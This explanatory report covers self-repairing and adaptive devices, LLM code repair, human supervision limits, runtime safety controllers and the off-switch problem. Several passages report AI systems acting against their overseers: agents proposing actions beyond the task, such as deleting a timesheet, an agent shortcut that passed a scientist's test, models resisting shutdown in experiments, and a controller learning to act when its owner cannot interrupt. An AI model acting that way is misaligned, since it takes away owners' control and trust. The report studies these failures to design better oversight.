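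The programs were short, typically about 40 lines, and both models are small and old by late 2026 standards. In the other model, Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers found a pattern of internal activity linked to the judgement that code contains a bug. When they weakened this pattern enough, the model stopped editing, which preserved every correct program but left all the faulty ones unrepaired. Simply making a repair program more cautious can therefore prevent damage to working code at the expense of fixing real bugs.

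### What tests and stronger models change

Tests offer a better way out. Suppose a device tests each new version and keeps the old one if the new one fails. If the tests catch a share *c* of the harmful edits and never reject a good one, the formula becomes

long-run share = 0.062 ÷ (0.062 + (1 − *c*) × 0.293)

Tests that catch 80% of harmful edits raise the long-run share from 17% to 51%, and tests that catch 95% raise it to 81%. Perfect tests would raise it to 100%, because they would let only repairs through. These figures are as rough as the 17%, but they show that the quality of the tests can matter more than the quality of the repairs.

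Real tests miss some faulty repairs. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three language models, including GPT-5, 832 known bugs from real software projects. Depending on the model and the task, 21.0% to 55.9% of the patches passed the tests written by the projects' developers. The researchers then examined 812 repairs by hand and judged 72.7% faulty. These included some that had passed every test, but also patches that had plainly failed, so the percentage doesn't measure how often tests miss a bad repair. In almost half of the faulty repairs, the model had misidentified the cause of the bug.

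GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models are considerably better at programming, so they would probably repair more of these bugs. However, Cai and colleagues gave the models only programs that were known to be broken, so the repair scores don't measure how often a model damages software that works. Owners need to know this too, because a device that looks for faults on its own will spend most of its time examining healthy software.

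A test also reflects somebody's view of correct behaviour, so it is another kind of reference state. A maker's tests might confirm that the boiler never overheats and that the timetable loads without errors. A patch that stopped warming the nursery at three in the morning would still pass, unless somebody had written a test for that. Owners could supply their own tests in ordinary words, such as "the nursery stays above 18 degrees", and the device could run them before accepting any repair.

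### Explanations that don't match the repair

An owner who can't judge a patch may not be able to rely on the explanation that comes with it. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that language-model systems repair up to 70% of the bugs in some benchmarks, but that their explanations are much less reliable. The researchers collected 1,756 explanations from three repair systems. Two experienced programmers independently compared each one with the bug report and the developers' own solution, and a third joined them when they disagreed or were unsure. They found 1,217 of the explanations (69.3%) to be wrong.

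The rate was 87.5% and 70.7% for two systems built on CodeLlama 13B, a small model from 2023, and 57.1% for one built on GPT-4o. Even the best of the three was wrong more often than right, though current models would probably do better.

A wrong explanation can reveal a bad repair that tests have missed. In one case, a program failed because it returned a stored piece of text without checking whether the text existed. One repair system added the missing check and explained it correctly. Another wrongly attributed the failure to returning the text at all, and its patch passed all the available tests but was still wrong. A programmer who knew the code could have spotted the error in the explanation, but most owners of heating controllers could not.

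Nguyen Tung and colleagues built a tool that automatically looks for wrong explanations from a repair system. It makes altered copies of the faulty program, some with the same bug in a different form and some with a different bug. It asks the repair system to explain how to fix each copy, then asks whether that explanation also applies to the original. If the answers contradict each other, the tool flags the explanation for the original program as wrong.

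On average, 92% of the explanations the check flagged were wrong, but it caught only 64% of the wrong ones, and half of those from the system built on GPT-4o. At those rates, about 200 wrong explanations and 280 correct ones from that system would pass, so an owner who read only the approved explanations would be misled about four times in ten. The check is useful for discarding bad explanations, but an explanation that passes still needs other evidence, such as a test of what the device does after the repair.

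### Robots that replace their own parts

Physical self-repair is at a much earlier stage. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in July 2025) describes robots built from identical bars at Columbia University. Each bar is 28 centimetres long, can stretch to 43 and has a magnet at each end that lets it join other bars at many angles. Six bars can form a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron moved downhill more than 66.5% faster when it picked up a seventh bar and used it like a walking stick.

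In the repair experiment, the robot replaced that seventh bar. Each bar can detach by pulling in its magnets when its battery runs low. The robot first attached itself to a fresh bar lying nearby. The old bar then let go and rolled down the slope. The robot tipped itself over twice, picked up the fresh bar and walked on.

Columbia Engineering's announcement, *Robots that Grow by Consuming Other Robots*, describes robots that can "heal" and quotes Hod Lipson, who runs the laboratory, as saying that people can't be relied on to maintain the machines of the future. But in every physical experiment, a person controlled the robots from a keyboard, either by commanding individual bars or by starting programmed movements. Sensors and automatic control are still future work.

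The operators made 37 attempts to fold a flat shape into a tetrahedron while the team adjusted the track, and they first succeeded on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment. When one robot helped lift another into shape, the team needed 61 trials to find a workable set-up and then succeeded in three of ten attempts. In 2,000 simulated runs with random commands instead of an operator, the bars formed several flat shapes but never a tetrahedron. The experiments show that the bodies can be repaired from spare parts, but not that a robot can decide when and how to make the repair.

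In another experiment, the robots crawled off a 30-centimetre ledge, broke apart on landing and had to regain their shape. One triangle lost a bar, which rolled down the slope and reattached in a different place, so that the three bars formed a star. The researchers counted this as a failure because they wanted a triangle. They had chosen that reference state themselves, and nothing in the bars marked a triangle as healthier than a star.

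If software replaces the operator, somebody will have to tell it what shape the robot should be, and the owner may later want a different shape. Wyder and colleagues also intend such robots to take parts from other machines. A household robot that did this would need a record of which machines its owner was willing to lose.

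## Can people supervise devices they rarely think about?

People can occasionally supervise devices they rarely think about, as long as something else picks out the few changes worth their attention. They can't do it by watching continuously, because they lose concentration when little happens, stop checking what has worked so far and approve too many requests. This matters because many safeguards for devices that adapt and repair themselves, from approving a plan to undoing a bad repair, work only if a person notices that there is something to decide.

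### The ironies of automation

The classic account of the problem is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge argued that designers automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, but then leave the operators the tasks that the designers don't know how to automate. These tasks are usually watching the machinery and taking over when it fails, and automation makes both harder.

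People need practice to take over from an automated system. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. Someone who has only watched for years may have become a novice again, yet they have to take over when something is already wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. They also need to know what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for this, but someone responding to an alarm doesn't have that much time. Bainbridge calls it the "final irony" that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training.

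Households get almost no training. A family whose heating controller has worked well for six winters probably knows less about it than they did in the first week, and a tenant who moves in later never learned to run it by hand. If it fails on a freezing night, somebody has to find the manual mode and work out how long the boiler should run.

Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it, and advised that automatic systems should fail obviously. Suppose the pump in a heating system is wearing out. The controller runs the boiler for longer, the rooms stay at 20 degrees, and nobody notices until the coldest week of the year, when the boiler has no capacity left. Self-repair can make this worse, because each successful workaround removes a sign of trouble.

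The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* applies the argument about lost practice to AI at work. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may lose the judgement that came from drafting them. The argument is plausible but probably weaker for some household devices, because people can feel that the bathroom is cold without knowing how to calculate a heating timetable. It is stronger for a car, because the person who takes over has to drive.

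### Watching for rare events

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to learn why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He had people watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and report its occasional double jumps. Participants' accuracy dropped steeply in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). Bainbridge concluded from such studies that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for unlikely faults for more than about half an hour.

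Drivers of automated cars also have trouble staying vigilant. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), people monitored the road for hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated car. As the drive went on, they detected far fewer hazards and reacted more slowly. They also found the task stressful. According to Rice Magazine, drivers in research on the same problem by Eric Greenlee and Pat DeLucia detected at most 88% of hazards, even in the first ten minutes.

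Tiredness alone doesn't explain the decline. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* describes a 2022 experiment in which people drove a simulated car either by hand or with partial automation, and pressed a button when they saw a vehicle stopped unsafely in their lane. The manual drivers did as well at the end as at the beginning. With automation, people raised more false alarms over time and became worse at telling dangerous vehicles from harmless ones.

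Psychologists disagree about what causes the usual decline. Hemmerich and colleagues report that some researchers attribute much of it to people becoming more reluctant to respond, perhaps from low motivation, rather than less able to see the signal. If those researchers are right, better incentives might help. The driving experiment doesn't fit that explanation well, because its participants responded too often.

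These results apply most directly to cars and to household robots that an owner has to watch, since people don't watch a heating controller for 40 minutes. For other devices, the results are mainly a reason not to rely on a live display of what the device is doing.

### Work that looks fine

People also become complacent and check a system less as it keeps working. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would catch mistakes that gave no warning. Thirty-six people with at least basic programming skills used an AI agent to write six short programs. Two programs were correct, two failed an automatic check, and two passed the check but were wrong. The researchers had told everyone that the check covered only basic functions.

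Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. When they missed one, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. In all but six of the 71 cases, they did something beyond the compulsory check, such as running an example or asking the agent to check its own code, but much of this extra checking could not have revealed the defect. For example, one program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. A test with a cancelled charge came out right, and only a test with a refund would have exposed the mistake.

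An obvious failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second group had only six people, so the result is tentative. If it holds for household devices, an owner who has just seen the heating controller fail will check its next change carefully, but will stop checking after one night when the heating works properly.

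Drivers have shown similar habits on real roads. In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) studied people who drove a Volvo with automated steering and speed control for four weeks. Drivers in one group were distracted more than 30% of the time they used the system, according to *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. Their distraction stayed high all month, so they didn't need a long run of good experiences before they looked away.

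### When a device asks too often

Instead of relying on people to watch it, a device can ask them to approve its actions. But people who receive many requests may start to approve them without reading, which researchers call approval fatigue. Software workers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had become less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the developers Anthropic and Perplexity both call approval fatigue a core vulnerability.

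Some people stop reading approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with AI agents that work on people's files, and finds that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do to the files.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the best evidence on ordinary users. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

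Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the actions that went too far. They spent 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, about eight seconds each. Some probably liked the extras, since 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight. But 35% also let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, which nobody had asked it to do.

Fatigue probably wasn't the main reason people approved excessive actions. For another group, an AI model automatically approved eight harmless actions and left only ten for people to review, including all seven that went too far. This group had fewer requests, and most of them deserved a refusal, yet it approved 46% of the excessive actions. Yan's experiment shows that people approve things they never asked for even when they are fresh. A request may be hard to refuse when it looks helpful and comes from a familiar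 assistant. The session lasted about 11 minutes, so the experiment can't show what happens after months of requests.

### An attention budget for one home

A rough calculation shows how little attention a household can spare. All the figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose a home has twenty devices, each of which makes ten changes a day, and the owner spends 30 seconds reviewing each change:

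20 × 10 × 30 seconds = 6,000 seconds = 100 minutes a day

Nobody would do this for long. So suppose that an alert picks out suspicious changes instead. One change in 1,000 is harmful, and the alert catches 90% of the harmful changes but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Of the 200 changes a day, 0.2 are harmful on average, or one every five days. Each day the alert therefore produces

0.2 × 0.90 = 0.18 true alarms and 199.8 × 0.05 ≈ 10 false alarms

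which is about 55 false alarms for each true one. The owner now spends only five minutes a day on reviews, but sees a real problem only once every five or six days, among dozens of harmless changes.

| Method | Changes to review per day | Time per day | Harmless changes for each harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 200 | 100 minutes | 999 |
| Alert that wrongly flags 5% | About 10 | 5 minutes | 55 |
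| Alert that wrongly flags 0.5% | About 1 | 35 seconds | 6 |

Because harmful changes are so rare, reducing false alarms helps much more than catching a few more of them. An alert that caught 99% of harmful changes instead of 90%, but still wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones, would produce 50 false alarms for each true one, only a small improvement on 55.

The owner also has to respond correctly. If they approved 40% of the harmful changes they saw, as Yan's participants did with excessive actions, they would stop only 0.90 × 0.60 = 54% of all harmful changes. They might well do worse, because only one alert in 56 here deserves a refusal, compared with seven of the 18 requests in Yan's experiment. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of a reviewer who tires. In the model, sending every action to the reviewer can be less safe than sending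 fewer. The paper does not include a test of this result on people.

Real devices may make fewer changes than this, and most harmful changes in a home would be minor, such as one that leaves the bathroom cold. A household could ignore alerts about those, but an alert about the gas valve might arrive among them.

### What a household can supply

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that putting a person in the loop achieves little unless that person knows enough about what the system can and can't do, sees enough of what it does, has meaningful control over its behaviour, and can intervene in time when it fails. Data & Society, an American research organisation, published the study in July 2026. It draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists test AI agents, so it offers no direct evidence about homes.

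Supervision was hard even in the laboratory. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging the speed for each fly and then for the group. An agent instead used a single fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so the result passed the scientists' test. They found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

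A family has some of the four, but is less well equipped than these scientists. Most owners have a fair amount of control, since they can set limits, turn the dial or switch the controller off. They also know things about the home that no engineer does, such as who is ill and which room the baby sleeps in. But few know how the controller learns or what would make it go wrong.

People notice only some of what their devices do. They notice a cold room when they are in it, but not a slow change, an empty house that stays warm or a sensor that the software has stopped using. A log wouldn't necessarily help, because it may be too long to read. Passi and Singh describe a study in which five cooperating AI agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one geography question. If people don't notice a problem, they intervene too late, and they can't intervene at all when everyone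 is asleep or on holiday.

Passi and Singh say that makers tend to concentrate on letting people intervene, because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than giving a useful explanation of what an agent has done. They want organisations that adopt AI agents to give supervisors time, training and authority. The owner of a household device gets the prompt but has no organisation to provide that support, and may still be blamed if something goes wrong.

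### Can better design make supervision work?

Bainbridge thought these were failures of design that designers could correct, and much of her paper is about remedies. The evidence for the main ones is mixed.

Alerts change behaviour, but not always as intended. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 drivers who were new to Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs the driver's attention. If the car didn't detect hands on the wheel, it showed a reminder, then added sounds, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of automatic steering for the rest of the trip. Over a month, the drivers received 3,858 reminders and 16 lockouts. They learned to respond faster, and fewer warnings escalated, but they also spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things. They had learned how long they could ignore the road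 before a warning became serious, and how to satisfy the alerts while only partly paying attention. The cars dated from 2020 and sensed only the steering wheel, so a system that tracks the driver's eyes might work better.

Filtering saves time without necessarily improving decisions. In Yan's experiment, the AI filter reduced the total time from 142 to 120 seconds and let nothing excessive through by itself, but people still approved nearly half of what it passed on to them. Yan also had a third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but this group blocked only 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% for people who decided on every action. This was mainly because participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of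 the excessive actions they were asked about. The "never" rules automatically blocked all 31 excessive actions they covered.

Periodic review looks more promising. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three programs had done before the other three began. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They didn't check more often, but they targeted their checks better. Some of the gain may have come from practice, and they remained just as confident when they were wrong. A household version might be a monthly summary that includes what the owner missed, such as three nights when the nursery fell below 18 degrees. The follow-up interviews with Nest owners worked rather like such a review, since asking people to look at their timetables revealed problems in several homes.

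It also helps if people can step in without a struggle. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 drivers in a simulator where the automated car silently steered towards a motorcyclist on every automated drive. In one mode, the driver and the car steered at the same time. In the other, the car gave way when the driver pushed firmly enough. The more the drivers had to fight the wheel, the less they felt that the car understood them. Resistance also weakened their sense of control, while gentle guidance that matched their intentions strengthened it. The drivers were mostly young people from one university, and the researchers treat the results as preliminary. Still, a wall dial that takes effect at once seems better than a setting three menus deep in an app.

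Professional monitors would have more time and skill than an owner. Skill helped in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, where beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although those groups had only six and seven people. A maker's staff could also spot a fault that affects one home in a thousand, which no single family could recognise as a pattern. But professionals become complacent too. The World Economic Forum cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55% of the time when the automation was wrong, even though they had the information to catch it. The staffing cost also depends on how often alerts flag harmless changes. With the invented figures above, one person reviewing for seven hours a day could cover about 80 homes if the alerts flagged 5% of harmless changes, and about 700 if they flagged 0.5%.

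Automated checks could do some of the supervision. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) calculates that if a person catches 80% of hazards and an AI program catches 70%, only 6% get past both (0.20 × 0.30). That holds only if their mistakes are unrelated. If the program catches nothing the person would have missed, the two together still miss 20%. For example, a program that checks a heating controller adds very little if it relies on the same faulty bedroom sensor, but it could add a lot if it used a separate thermometer.

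Makers could also measure how much supervision a product needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A buyer who saw only the accuracy figures would miss this difference in supervision.

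None of this helps when a failure develops within seconds. Bainbridge recommended a reliable automatic response for such failures, whatever it cost. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the system.

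## How can a changing device be kept within limits, and stopped?

Engineers can keep a changing device within limits by adding a second, simpler controller that can overrule the adaptive one. The adaptive software can then change freely, as long as it can't alter the second controller or the limit. This works even when nobody is watching the device. Stopping a device is a separate problem, because some devices cause harm when they are off, and a self-repairing device may treat a shutdown as a fault.

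### A simple controller in reserve

The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) divides into three parts. A high-performance controller, often a neural network, normally runs the device. A safe controller does less, but is simple enough for engineers to verify. A safety monitor checks the device's state and selects which controller runs it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority, since the adaptive controller proposes actions but can carry them out only while the monitor allows it.

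Suppose a family wants its bedroom never to fall below 16°C. The adaptive controller decides when to run the boiler, and a plain thermostat program serves as the safe controller. The thermostat can't wait until the room reaches 16°C, because radiators take time to warm up. In this invented example, the room loses 0.5°C an hour without heating, the monitor checks it every 10 minutes, and the room goes on cooling for 30 minutes after the boiler starts. The thermostat must therefore take over at

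limit + cooling rate × (time between checks + heating delay) = 16 + 0.5 × (1/6 + 1/2) ≈ 16.3°C

It might then keep control until the room reaches 17°C. Without that gap, the two controllers could swap places every few minutes.

A monitor can also block individual commands, such as one that sets the target below 16°C. This is easier to build but gives less protection, because a room with a target of 18°C can still fall to 14°C if the boiler fails.

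Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, used a block of this kind in an occupied house in Indiana. A learning controller set the heat pump's target temperature for a month, and a fixed layer of software barred any target below 17°C. The controller saved about 21% of the heat pump's energy compared with a constant target, although the uncertainty was large (2.6% to 38.3%). The occupants still reported discomfort three times. The first report came on the second day, when the controller let the house get cold. The other two came when the house was at 18°C, which was above the limit and matched the occupants' stated preference.

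A limit therefore prevents the worst outcomes but not drift within the permitted range. A minimum of 16°C would not have stopped the controller that gradually lowered the temperature in a woman's bedroom from 18 to 17°C.

The safe controller can be whatever ran the device before. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a learning controller that managed the cooling systems of two commercial buildings and handed control back to the existing rules whenever none of its possible actions was safe.

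### What engineers can prove

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish between a device that is within its limits now and one that can stay within them. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour has not hit the wall, but it can no longer avoid it. Engineers therefore look for a safe set, a group of states within which the safe controller can keep the device indefinitely. If the monitor always switches to the safe controller before the device leaves that set, the device stays within its limits whatever the adaptive controller does.

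This guarantee is especially valuable for a device that learns, because it covers behaviour the device hasn't learned yet. Engineers also don't have to repeat the proof each time the adaptive software changes. In some devices even the backup is too complex to verify in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks made while the device runs can replace that verification.

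However, the proof applies to a mathematical model of the device, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if the real device behaves very differently from the model. If someone opens the bedroom window and the room starts losing 2°C an hour, a thermostat that takes over at 16.3°C will let the room fall to 15°C. It would have to take over at 17.3°C to keep the room above the 16°C limit. On an exceptionally cold night, the radiators might not be able to hold the room at 16°C, whatever the takeover temperature.

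The designer could assume that the window is always open and choose 17.3°C. But if the family wants the room at 17°C overnight, the plain thermostat would control the heating all night and the learning would be useless. Engineers call this excess caution conservatism, and much of the research on Simplex tries to reduce it without losing the guarantee.

The proof also assumes that the adaptive software can't interfere with the monitor. Nesti and colleagues ran the two controllers in isolated parts of one computer and gave the safe part no internet connection. They tested this on a small rover by simulating an attacker who doubled the speed the rover's neural network could request. The safe controller reduced the speed near walls, and the rover finished its course without a collision.

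Engineers sometimes leave out the part of the proof that requires the monitor to check where the next command would take the device. Strictly, the monitor should make this check, because a single bad command could push the device beyond recovery. Nesti and colleagues skipped it in another experiment, in which a controller balanced a pendulum, because computing time was short and they considered their safe set cautious enough. They saw no failures from the omission, but they advise other designers to account for the problem.

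### A test on a real robot

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a proof holds for a physical machine. The wheeled robot, intended for work such as delivering parcels, had to stay within 1 metre of a planned path. Every 0.05 seconds, a monitor predicted where the proposed command would take the robot. A safe controller took over if it might not be able to recover from there.

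The researchers first simulated the robot using the equations from the proof. In each of 4,000 runs, they reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. Looking one step ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. They then caused the same kind of fault in the physical robot as it drove in circles.

| How far ahead the monitor looked | Largest distance from the path |
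|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 seconds) | 11.44 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 seconds) | 2.31 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 seconds) | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 seconds) | 0.68 m |

The equations left out effects such as slipping wheels and the time the motors take to respond. With a 15-step look-ahead, the robot stayed within its limit in every test. In another trial, with a 12-step look-ahead, a neural network drove the robot along an urban test track three times. The safe controller intervened about once per run, for around a second, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path.

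The results suggest that Simplex works on real machines, but only with a safety margin that the proof didn't supply. Jäger and colleagues found the margin by testing one robot, and a wet pavement might require a larger margin. They hope to include wheel slip and motor delays in future proofs. The maker of a heating controller would face a similar problem, because houses cool at different rates.

### Override and rollback

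Automatic limits can also overrule people. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system on American F-16 fighter jets that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a tight turn, and the jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

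Its designers nevertheless ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. A conscious pilot can interrupt a recovery, choose between two levels of protection or switch the system off. Having these options made pilots more willing to trust it. One pilot thought a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to turn it off, so the system waits until less than 1.5 seconds remain. The designers based that figure on a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt uncomfortable.

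The same priorities would suit a heating controller. Turning the dial should override the learned timetable, and the owner should be able to lower the 16°C limit even though the adaptive software can't. Some overrides should also expire. If the owner suspends the limit to air the bedroom, the limit should return automatically after an hour.

A rollback helps when someone notices a bad change only after the device has made it. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes software that repairs network equipment at Microsoft. The software saves each machine's configuration before changing it, then checks the result for a set period. If the checks fail or performance gets worse, it restores the saved configuration without waiting for an engineer.

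A heating controller could do the same and also give the owner an undo button. But a rollback can't reverse physical effects, such as a burst pipe or a dose of insulin already in someone's body, so the device has to prevent the actions that cause them.

### When "off" is unsafe

A device needs a safe state to go to when something fails, and that state depends on what the device does. Hobbs and colleagues note that a ground vehicle can usually stop, but an aeroplane has to keep circling and a spacecraft may need to move to a safe orbit. Switching off a heating system in winter can freeze the pipes and endanger a frail person, so a better safe state is to run on a plain thermostat set to 16°C.

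Switching off an implant can be fatal. A person whose heart depends on a pacemaker needs it to keep pacing even if its adaptive functions fail. Many pacemakers switch to a fixed rhythm when someone holds a magnet over them, so they keep pacing but stop adjusting to the heart. An artificial pancreas, which measures blood sugar and delivers insulin, can do harm by giving too much or too little. A modest preset dose is usually safer than an unreliable controller or no insulin.

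Designers also have to decide how a device leaves its safe state. In Nesti and colleagues' rover, a person had to acknowledge an emergency stop before the neural network could drive again. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design, the simple controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. Their version retrains the neural network and then returns control to it. In an artificial pancreas, one of the systems they applied it to, this could spare a patient a long period of poorer treatment, but the patient then depends on the software to judge whether the retraining worked. If a heating system's safe state only leaves the house chilly, the system can wait for the owner's approval before it resumes normal control.

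"Off" is also unclear when several devices share one function. A heating system may consist of a wall unit, radiator valves, a phone app, the maker's server and another company's window sensor. If the owner unplugs the wall unit, the valves may stay in their last positions, and the server may resend the old timetable once the unit reconnects. Connections also fail by accident. In Mulayim and colleagues' month-long trial, faults in measurement and online connections interrupted the learning controller five times, for about seven days in total.

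One solution is to give each part its own safe state. The wall unit could send a regular signal, known as a heartbeat, and a valve that received none for an hour would then hold its room at 16°C. An owner would also need a single stop command that every part obeys, so companies would have to agree on one.

### When a shutdown looks like a fault

If an owner deliberately stops the heating program, it goes silent as it would after a crash, so the repair program may start it again. Designers may even have made it a basic purpose of the system to stay on. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (Baker, Wojcik and Phillips, 2025) lists survival among the four main functions of any autonomous system, because a system that stops operating can't achieve its goals. This makes sense for a spacecraft that nobody can visit, but it could cause trouble in a home when the owner wants to switch the system off.

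Kubernetes, the platform that TNO's self-repairing software runs on, shows how to avoid the mistake. An operator declares how many copies of a program should be running. If the operator kills one, Kubernetes starts another to restore the declared number. If the operator instead changes the number to zero, the program stays off, because the operator has changed the reference state and being off no longer counts as a fault.

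A household device could apply the same principle with a few rules:

- The stop button records a command before it shuts anything down, and the repair program checks for that command before every repair.
- Adaptive and repair software can read the command but can't delete it.
- The command survives restarts and updates until an authorised person cancels it.
- The managing system stops first, so that it can't revive the managed system.

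TNO's command to switch its repair software to monitoring-only mode serves a similar purpose. After such a stop, a heating controller should keep its plain thermostat running. It should also have a separate physical switch that cuts the boiler's power in an emergency without relying on any software.

### The off-switch game

A device that plans ahead could have a reason to prevent its own shutdown, even if nobody programmed it to survive, because it couldn't reach its goal while switched off. Some language models have resisted shutdown in experiments. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studied when such a device would let a person decide whether to switch it off.

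"The Off-Switch Game" models a robot designed to do what is best for a human. The robot has incomplete information about what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose a heating controller calculates in this way and is considering turning the heating down for a week. There is an 80% chance that the family has gone on holiday, in which case the saving is worth +10 to them. There is a 20% chance that someone is at home ill, and then the result is worth −20. If the controller switches itself off, the result is worth 0. Acting immediately is worth

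0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

A perfect judge would allow the action when it was good and stop it when it was bad, so asking one is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The controller therefore does better by asking. But suppose the person makes the right decision only 60% of the time, whether the action is good or bad. Asking is then worth

0.8 × 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.4 × (−20) = 4.8 − 1.6 = 3.2

This is less than 4, so the controller would act without asking. In this example, asking a person is worthwhile only if they are right more than two-thirds of the time. The table shows how that threshold changes with the controller's confidence.

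| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of asking a perfect judge | Value of asking someone who is right 60% of the time | Accuracy that makes asking worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 0.4 | 57% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 3.2 | 67% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 5.3 | 90% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general result that, with a perfectly rational human, asking is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The human's decision is informative because a rational person switches the robot off only when the action would be harmful. A shutdown caused by a lightning strike would reveal nothing about the action.

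They conclude that designers should make machines suitably uncertain about their goals. The table also suggests a problem for devices that learn. As a controller becomes more confident, asking people is worthwhile only if they are more reliable, so the controller may stop asking even though its goal hasn't changed. Its confidence could also be misplaced, for example if it learned the family's habits from a faulty sensor.

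People often supervise machines poorly, so the case where a person's judgment is imperfect matters most in practice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a machine shouldn't always defer, and give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't let a toddler switch it off on the way to preschool. But a device could apply the same reasoning to a competent adult. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise finds that a robot has less reason to allow a shutdown if it is too certain about what a person wants and knows that the person is irrational.

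Other objections concern the model's assumptions. Asking has no downside in the game, but a family may resent constant questions. In the example, if being asked makes the family worse off by more than 4, the controller should act without asking, even when the judge is perfect. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds that the human and the robot are unlikely to start with the same beliefs, although its own model assumes they do, and that they would normally interact more than once. The result also depends on the robot's goal being what is best for the human, so it wouldn't protect the owner of a controller designed mainly to reduce an energy company's costs.

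The game therefore gives a good reason to build uncertainty into the device, but a household shouldn't rely on that uncertainty for an emergency stop, since only an independent switch works whatever the device calculates.

### Learning from interruptions

Stopping a learning device may change what it learns. Suppose a boiler controller learns from rewards, and its owner often switches it off because the boiler wakes him at five in the morning. The controller might learn to start the boiler at three, when he is too deeply asleep to interrupt it.

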